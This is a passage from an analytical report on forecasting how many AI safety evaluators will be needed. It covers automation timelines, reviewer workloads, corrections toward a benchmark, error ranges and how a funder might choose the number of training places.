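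Staffing needs depend even more on how fast the gain grows than on its present size. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to forecast the automation of coding by subtracting one from the speed-up it gives engineers and estimating how long the result takes to double. In the worked forecast, the starting value is 1.43 − 1 = 0.43. If this value doubles every year, the gain after two years is 2.71 and 120 evaluations take 111 people. If it doubles every six months, the gain after two years is 7.9 and the same evaluations take 38 people.

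### Dates for the automation of AI research

In a September report, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a more capable system sooner. They all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

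Their dates have moved quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved his median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group's dates hardly changed in August but moved again in November.

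The November change rests mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this is uncertain: the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

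These dates come from a company trying to build such a system and from a group that expects it very soon, so a staffing forecast also needs a scenario in which automation takes much longer. The milestones also do not translate directly into numbers of evaluators. OpenAI's automated researcher would still have human supervisors, and a company that no longer needed people to do research might still employ them to decide whether the results were safe to use.

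### Fewer people to do the work, more to judge it

The simplest argument that automation will reduce demand for safety staff comes from OpenAI, which says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. At OpenAI, agents already replace some of the help researchers get from colleagues. Fewer researchers attend the sessions where other teams help them fix experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions.

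Monitoring at Anthropic shows how much review work software can take over. In September, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that the company's automated systems flagged about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further checks and passed about 50 of them to people. If each record took a person ten minutes, checking all 100,000 would require about 540 full-time staff, while checking 50 would take about a quarter of one person's time. The demand for reviewers therefore depends heavily on how far the company trusts its software to choose the right records for people to check.

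The opposite argument is that as research becomes easier to produce, people have more of it to judge. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. In the six months before its September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The Rundown AI gives an example from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

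Companies are also adding checks. After a security incident in July, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Faster development could also add to the workload. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If developers also released models 1.7 times as often, the number of evaluations would rise from 60 to 102. With evaluators 1.43 times as productive, the work would take 179 people, compared with 150 without either effect of AI.

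Both arguments can be right if they apply to different people. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes producing a piece of work (execution) from judging whether it is correct and fit for use (evaluation). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in the American government's occupational database on a scale from pure evaluation to pure execution. Four people then scored 200 of the tasks. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with their average, although any two of the people typically differed by about 24 points out of 100 on a task.

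Employment grew more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations in every period Gan examined since 2012. That fits the idea that demand is shifting towards judgement, but it is weak evidence about AI because the pattern began long before generative AI and did not detectably change after 2022. The pattern also mostly reflects differences between broad occupational groups, such as office support and healthcare, and largely disappears within them. Gan found no sign that young workers in execution-heavy occupations had lost ground since 2022, though the data did not cover hiring.

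Other studies that Gan cites did find effects on beginners. In one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers after late 2022. In another, firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI ended up with about 9 percent fewer junior staff than other firms because they hired fewer. Their senior employment did not change. But a third study found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply once it accounted for remote work.

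Gan's model also shows when more output requires more evaluators. If machines can check a share *m* of the output and people have to check the rest, then

*share checked = m + (1 − m) × human capacity / human workload*

as long as capacity is smaller than the workload. In Gan's example, machines check 20 percent and people have time for half of the remainder, so 60 percent gets checked. If output doubles, the figure falls to 40 percent, and only twice as many reviewers would restore it. If machines could check everything, no extra people would be necessary.

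ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, still gets about four reviews per paper, although reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. It managed this partly by requiring, from 2025, that every paper have an author who signs up as a reviewer. The conference thus found many of its reviewers among people who were already involved, much as European companies did with data protection officers. Average review length has fallen from 507 words in 2022 to 439, and reviewers' confidence has fallen from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale since 2019. Gan does not claim that AI caused these changes.

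Gan's last prediction is that, if people learn to judge work by doing it, employers who give junior tasks to AI will later have fewer seniors who can evaluate work. The number of seniors would stay the same until the missing juniors would have been promoted, then fall slowly. If 3.3 percent of seniors leave each year, as in Gan's illustration, half of the eventual decline takes about 21 years. At the 10 percent assumed in the worked forecast, it takes under seven. Nobody has tested this prediction, since Gan's employment data end in 2025, before the effect could have appeared.

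Because of this distinction, a staffing forecast should report juniors and seniors separately. Suppose agents halve the junior hours in the 120 evaluations but add 20 percent to the senior hours, because seniors have more output to check. The work then takes 60 juniors instead of 120, and 72 seniors instead of 60. With managers and operations staff unchanged, the total falls from 210 to 162. A forecast of total headcount alone would not show the need for 12 more seniors.

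### Horizon, scenarios and indicators

These facts allow a numerical forecast with a range for the first year and a set of scenarios for the second. Beyond that, the productivity term could take almost any value. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on shorter tasks in seven months, and a two-year forecast made in December 2026 ends after both OpenAI's date for automated researchers and that of Lifland and colleagues. A forecaster should say that two years is long enough for planning fellowships but too short to guide someone choosing a doctorate.

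The scenarios for the second year should differ in the amount of testing as well as in the progress of AI. In the table, "rapid automation" means that AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, which leaves 19 percent of the hours. All the figures are illustrative.

| Scenario | Evaluations a year | Hours left after AI's help | People the work requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and tools stay as they are | 60 | 70% | 105 |
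| Testing doubles | 120 | 70% | 210 |
| Rapid automation, same amount of testing | 60 | 19% | 29 |
| Rapid automation, eight times as much testing | 480 | 19% | 228 |
| Testing doubles, but a main funder withdraws | 120 | 70% | 210, with money for 89 |

The forecaster should publish each scenario's probability, number of funded posts and split by role. The forecast would account for a new law by the number of evaluations it requires. Two of the scenarios have similar totals, 210 and 228, but the jobs would be very different. In the second, most of the remaining work would be tasks that AI could not do quickly, probably including much of the judging, so people trained only to run tests would be poorly prepared.

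Each term also needs an indicator that shows when to change it.

| Indicator | What it updates | Present source |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations ordered and hours spent on each | Workload | Evaluators' own records, such as METR's staffing of its Anthropic assessment |
| Tasks that agents complete without help, and successes that needed intervention | Productivity gain | OpenAI |
| Share of research that AI leads, and agent records passed to people | Productivity gain and demand for reviewers | Anthropic |
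| Funded vacancies, time to fill them and pay, for seniors and juniors separately | Applicants and money | Employers' own records |
| Juniors hired, and newcomers per mentor | Mentoring limit and future supply of seniors | Employers and fellowship programmes |

Quarterly updates would suit indicators that change this fast. The forecaster should also decide in advance how large a change would require a new calculation, such as a 10-percentage-point change in the share of tasks that agents complete alone. Each revision should show the old and new figures for the same date.

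AI companies choose what to measure and can change the definitions. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, but the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's success rate. A forecaster who switched between the two measures from one update to the next could mistake the difference for a change in how much work AI does.

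## How far to discount a staffing forecast, and how many people to train

To decide how many evaluators to train, a funder has to correct the staffing forecast, estimate how uncertain the resulting gap between funded jobs and qualified people is, and weigh the harm of training too few people against the harm of training too many. In the invented example used throughout this section, a forecaster expects employers to have money for 1,800 evaluators in two years' time but only 1,100 qualified people to be available, a shortage of 700.

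### Moving the forecast towards a benchmark

The correction moves each side of the forecast part of the way towards a naive benchmark:

*adjusted forecast = benchmark + w × (forecast − benchmark)*

The weight *w* ranges from 0, which replaces the forecast with the benchmark, to 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. If past trends would give 1,200 funded posts and 1,300 qualified people, a weight of 0.5 lowers forecast demand from 1,800 to 1,500 and raises forecast supply from 1,100 to 1,200. The predicted shortage falls from 700 to 300.

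The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed this correction for experts' guesses in *Intuitive Prediction*. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The less predictable sales are, the closer the estimate should be to 4,000. The fraction of the distance to move from 4,000 toward 12,000 is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If the publisher has no records but could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, they suggest estimating the correlation as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives 8,800 copies. This shortcut is crude, because if predictions and outcomes are normally distributed, an 80 percent success rate implies a correlation of 0.81, which gives nearly 10,500 copies.

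A forecaster with a record can estimate the weight directly:

*w = sum of (forecast − benchmark) × (outcome − benchmark) / sum of (forecast − benchmark)²*

Suppose three past forecasts were 100, 200 and 400 above the benchmark, and the outcomes were 100 above, 50 below and 250 above it. These cases give a weight of 0.48. Dropping the third case changes the weight to 0, and dropping the second changes it to 0.65, so three cases are far too few to estimate it.

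The record for AI safety staff is even thinner. It is mainly McAleese's forecast of 484 technical staff in 2025, when he later counted about 620. The best weight on that forecast would have been 1.7 against a benchmark of no growth from 300, because the forecast had too little growth, but about zero against the earlier trend of 27 percent a year, which gives 618. The older cases are no more consistent. For nurses, the best weight was negative, because the official forecast was for a slight fall and the number rose a lot.

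These cases therefore support only a rough choice, and 0.5 is a sensible starting point. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) notes that simple averages of forecasts often do as well as theoretically optimal weights, because estimates of those weights are noisy. It describes a method that starts with equal weights and adjusts them gradually as data come in. A funder could go above 0.5 for next year's supply, since most of those people are already in training, and below it for longer horizons. Even population forecasts are less accurate further ahead. According to the National Research Council, BLS's 1980 forecast of the 1995 adult population was 6.3 percent too low, and its 1989 forecast was 1.4 percent too low.

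### Finding comparable forecasts

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to show how such forecasts usually turn out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued and finished the curriculum in eight years.

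British planners now apply this idea routinely. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the adjustments for optimism that the Treasury and the Department for Transport require in project appraisals came from reference classes. The report also proposes testing a detailed forecast for bias by checking that it either matches its reference class or comes with clear evidence of why the case is different.

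Past staffing forecasts have been both too high and too low, so a reference class for staffing can show how wide the range should be, but it does not justify cutting every forecast by a fixed percentage. Rail planners can correct in a known direction because, in Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average, and passenger numbers were 51.4 percent lower than forecast.

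Choosing the reference class is also difficult. BLS's 800 occupations provide plenty of data, but most are large and well established. Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the unit when cases look too different to compare, for example by using percentage overruns instead of costs. A funder could likewise collect the ratio of outcome to forecast for small, new specialties. The ratio was 1.3 for McAleese's forecast and about 7 for the forecast of European data protection officers. Two cases are too few to establish a distribution, but both outcomes exceeded their forecasts, so a funder may need to raise a forecast rather than lower it.

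Flyvbjerg concedes that past cases may not predict an unprecedented outcome. AI systems taking over most evaluation work would be such an outcome. Kahneman and Tversky answer this objection by arguing that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. That is a good reason to discount a claim that this field is unique, but a funder should still keep rapid automation as a separate scenario. The evidence for Kahneman and Tversky's correction is also limited, since they wrote in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

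### Carrying the errors into the gap

After the correction, demand is 1,500 and supply is 1,200. Suppose the standard errors, which measure the typical size of a miss, are 375 for demand and 240 for supply. These are 25 and 20 percent of the estimates, similar to BLS's average errors for individual occupations. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

*√(375² + 240²) = 445*

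The gap is 300, and its standard error is about one and a half times that. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a one in four chance of no shortage, and a 90 percent range runs from a surplus of about 430 to a shortage of about 1,030. Flyvbjerg describes the same compounding of errors in rail projects, where benefit-cost ratios combine two uncertain forecasts and are often off by a factor of several.

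Demand and supply errors may not be independent. With a correlation of *r* between them, the formula becomes

*√(375² + 240² − 2 × r × 375 × 240)*

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the gap | Chance of no shortage | Chance of a shortage above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 329 | 18% | 2% |
| 0 | 445 | 25% | 6% |
| −0.5 | 537 | 29% | 10% |

A positive correlation is likely if public interest in AI brings in both money and applicants. A slump in the technology industry would produce a negative one, because donors and companies would cut posts while laid-off engineers looked for new work. A funder who can't tell which is more likely should calculate both cases.

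The standard errors should come from past misses, because the ranges people give are usually too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure contains the answer, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and quickly learn the results. Giving a forecast some weight narrows the range only slightly. If past forecasts had a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, the proper range is only 8 percent narrower than the spread of outcomes in the reference class.

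High and low scenarios do not replace these calculations. The National Research Council warned that readers mistake such scenarios for statistical limits, especially when each scenario combines events that are not independent. It considered uncertainty about the model itself the most serious kind. For example, a normal curve around 300 does not include the chance that the forecaster has misunderstood how employers will use AI.

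### Choosing the number of training places

Even a perfectly calibrated range does not tell a funder how many people to train. That also depends on which mistake is worse. Economists study this choice as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, the origin of the modern version, wrote that their idea of an inventory could include "disposable reserves of manpower". The rule is to choose the quantity at this point in the range of possible demand:

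*percentile = cost of being short / (cost of being short + cost of surplus)*

If being one evaluator short is three times as bad as having one too many, the number to train is the 75th percentile of demand, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. In the example, that is 300 + 0.67 × 445, or about 600 places. At that point, one more trainee has a 25 percent chance of being needed, which would save 3 units, and a 75 percent chance of being surplus, which would waste 1 unit. The expected saving and the expected waste are both 0.75 units, so adding another place no longer helps. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) contains a short proof that this rule holds for any distribution of demand.

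| Cost of a missing person : cost of a surplus person | Percentile | Training places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25th | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 300 |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | 600 |
| 9 : 1 | 90th | 870 |
| 99 : 1 | 99th | 1,340 |

The ratio of costs affects the answer more than the correlation between errors does. At a cost ratio of three to one, changing the correlation would move the answer only between about 520 and 660. These figures count people who finish training and look for work in the field, so if a fifth of trainees drop out, the programme needs 750 places to produce 600 evaluators.

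Nobody can measure the cost ratio precisely. Arrow and colleagues acknowledged that organisations outside business can estimate such costs only broadly, but pointed out that choosing a safety margin implicitly puts a value on the damage from running out. A funder can therefore calculate the ratio that a given number of places implies. Paying for 870 places makes sense only if a missing evaluator is about nine times as costly as a surplus one, and a funder who thinks that ratio is too high should pay for fewer.

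The rule also assumes that any trainee can fill any vacancy. MATS Research found that the people who build safeguards into AI companies' products need senior engineering skills, and that the companies mostly recruit them internally. If 200 of the 300 vacancies were for such engineers, a fellowship for beginners could fill at most 100.

### Should safety programmes overshoot on purpose?

If too little testing could lead to a catastrophe, being one evaluator short might seem hundreds of times as harmful as having one evaluator unemployed. Following the rule would then mean training almost as many people as the field could conceivably need.

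In the best published case for expansion, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal (2026) argues instead that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field can nearly double their own lifetime impact. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on a team that gave more than $150 million in 2025 to projects that bring people into this kind of work. In the team's 2023 survey of people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, 60 percent listed something the team had funded among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal acknowledges the sample may be unrepresentative, partly because organisations that do capacity building helped find respondents. The survey supports the claim that programmes can change careers, but it didn't measure how many more people employers could use.

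Trainees can also create jobs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grew out of its founder's time at MATS, and MATS says 10 percent of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. If a tenth of 600 trainees founded organisations and each raised money for five jobs, they would create 300, as many as the whole predicted shortage. But donors would have to fund these jobs, and the new organisations would compete for the same experienced staff.

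The argument from catastrophe has a more basic flaw. The cost of being one person short is the value of what that person would have contributed, not the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe is worth $1 trillion and that one more well-supervised evaluator lowers its probability by one in a million. That evaluator's contribution is worth $1 million. If a surplus trainee costs $100,000, the ratio is ten to one and the rule gives about 890 places. If the recruit has no supervisor and lowers the probability by only one in 100 million, the contribution is worth $10,000, the ratio falls to one to ten, and the rule gives no places.

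Because hiring depends on mentors as well as money, the first newcomers may add a great deal and later ones very little. If the field can supervise only 200 more people, a 201st training place adds little, even if being one evaluator short does enormous harm. More places would be justified only if the field had more mentors or found recruits who don't need them.

Surplus trainees can also make a shortage worse by taking up senior staff's time. Increasing training places from 600 to 1,340 would add 740 people. At 200 hours of mentoring each, they would need 148,000 hours, or a year of full-time work from about 92 senior staff, some of whom would otherwise be testing models. Bergal suggests that many new hires at organisations such as METR and Apollo would have more impact if they built training programmes instead. That might help over several years, but in the meantime it would take staff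 away from direct work.

Trainees bear much of the remaining burden. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours trying to switch fields. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a single job. Most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article by the same team, so their experience may not be typical. But one employer received 670 applications for one job. If each took five hours, together they took 3,350 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

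Some posts still stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post unfilled than risk a bad hire. Better recruitment might therefore fill some jobs faster than another training programme would. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests, for example, that fellowships could share the names of strong applicants they had to reject. It also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so paying for more places may not produce more trainees.

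False alarms also do slower harm by creating distrust. As in Teitelbaum's cycles, people who lose out after a false alarm may discourage later recruits, and a field that needs experienced people in five years can't easily do without those recruits.

Moderate overshooting is still reasonable where mentors are available and newcomers can easily find other work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that advice against working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong. This is stronger evidence for having taken a risk on a small programme than for expanding a large one.

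### Commitments that are easy to reverse

The harm from a surplus depends on the kind of training funded. Someone who finds no job after a three-month fellowship has lost much less than someone who finds none after a five-year doctorate. Suppose we score the harm from a missing evaluator as 3, from a surplus fellow as 1 and from a surplus PhD as 6. The rule then gives the 75th percentile for fellowships, or 600 places, but only the 33rd for doctorates, or about 110. If forecasting further ahead for doctorates also doubled the standard error, the rule would give no doctoral places. Greater uncertainty calls for more places when a shortage is the worse mistake and fewer when a surplus is.

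Flexible staffing usually costs more. Malaki (2022), in a thesis on hospital staffing, notes that temporary skilled workers let employers adjust their numbers but generally cost more than permanent ones. In a hypothetical case, a shortage is equally likely to be 600 people or none. The funder can pay for 600 training places now at $100,000 each, or wait a year to find out whether the shortage is real and, if it is, pay $150,000 each for a faster course. Paying now costs $60 million. Waiting costs $90 million half the time, or $45 million on average, which saves $15 million. But half the time it also leaves 600 posts empty for a year, so waiting is cheaper only if an empty post costs less than $50,000 a year.

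Evaluation posts may well be worth more than that, so waiting is not always the cautious choice. A funder can pay now for the training places that would be useful in most scenarios and keep money for a second group. Whether to fund that group should depend on a measurement chosen in advance, such as the number of funded junior vacancies still open after three months.

Work trials are another way to limit the commitment. Some employers told MATS Research that four-week trials would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. Adjusting university enrolment every year is less promising. The National Research Council warned that enrolment ceilings tied to short-term forecasts tend to destabilise the market, because universities cannot easily expand or shrink their staff quickly.

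Funders can also take on some of the risk. A reader of Bergal's essay proposed insurance for people who try to start field-building projects. If they failed and couldn't find another decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. If funders extended this to trainees, a forecast that was too high would cost them money, which would give them a direct reason to avoid exaggerating a shortage. For example, if 300 surplus trainees each needed $3,000 a month for six months, the funder would owe $5.4 million.

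### A checklist for reading a shortage claim

The National Research Council recommends that forecasters state their assumptions, document their data and methods, and track their past performance. The questions below apply that advice to someone else's claim.

1. What exactly is missing, and by when? A claim about "talent" should specify a role, a level of experience and a number of full-time equivalents.
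2. Who will pay? Ask how many of the posts have a budget, and count the rest as need.
3. Has pay risen compared with that of people who have similar abilities and years of training? The Council considered this easier to establish than the number of people the market will require.
4. What happens to the gap if demand is a quarter lower? If it disappears, the claim depends mainly on the demand forecast, and that is the part to check.
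5. Does the forecast beat a simple trend? Ask for the forecaster's earlier figures alongside the outcomes, and start with a weight of 0.5 if there are none.
6. Where does the range come from? Past errors are the best source, and two scenarios do not show how likely anything between or beyond them is.
7. Could the proposed trainees fill the vacant posts, and who would supervise them?
8. What does the forecaster gain if people believe the claim?
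9. If the shortage doesn't appear, who bears the cost, and how soon can the funder stop?
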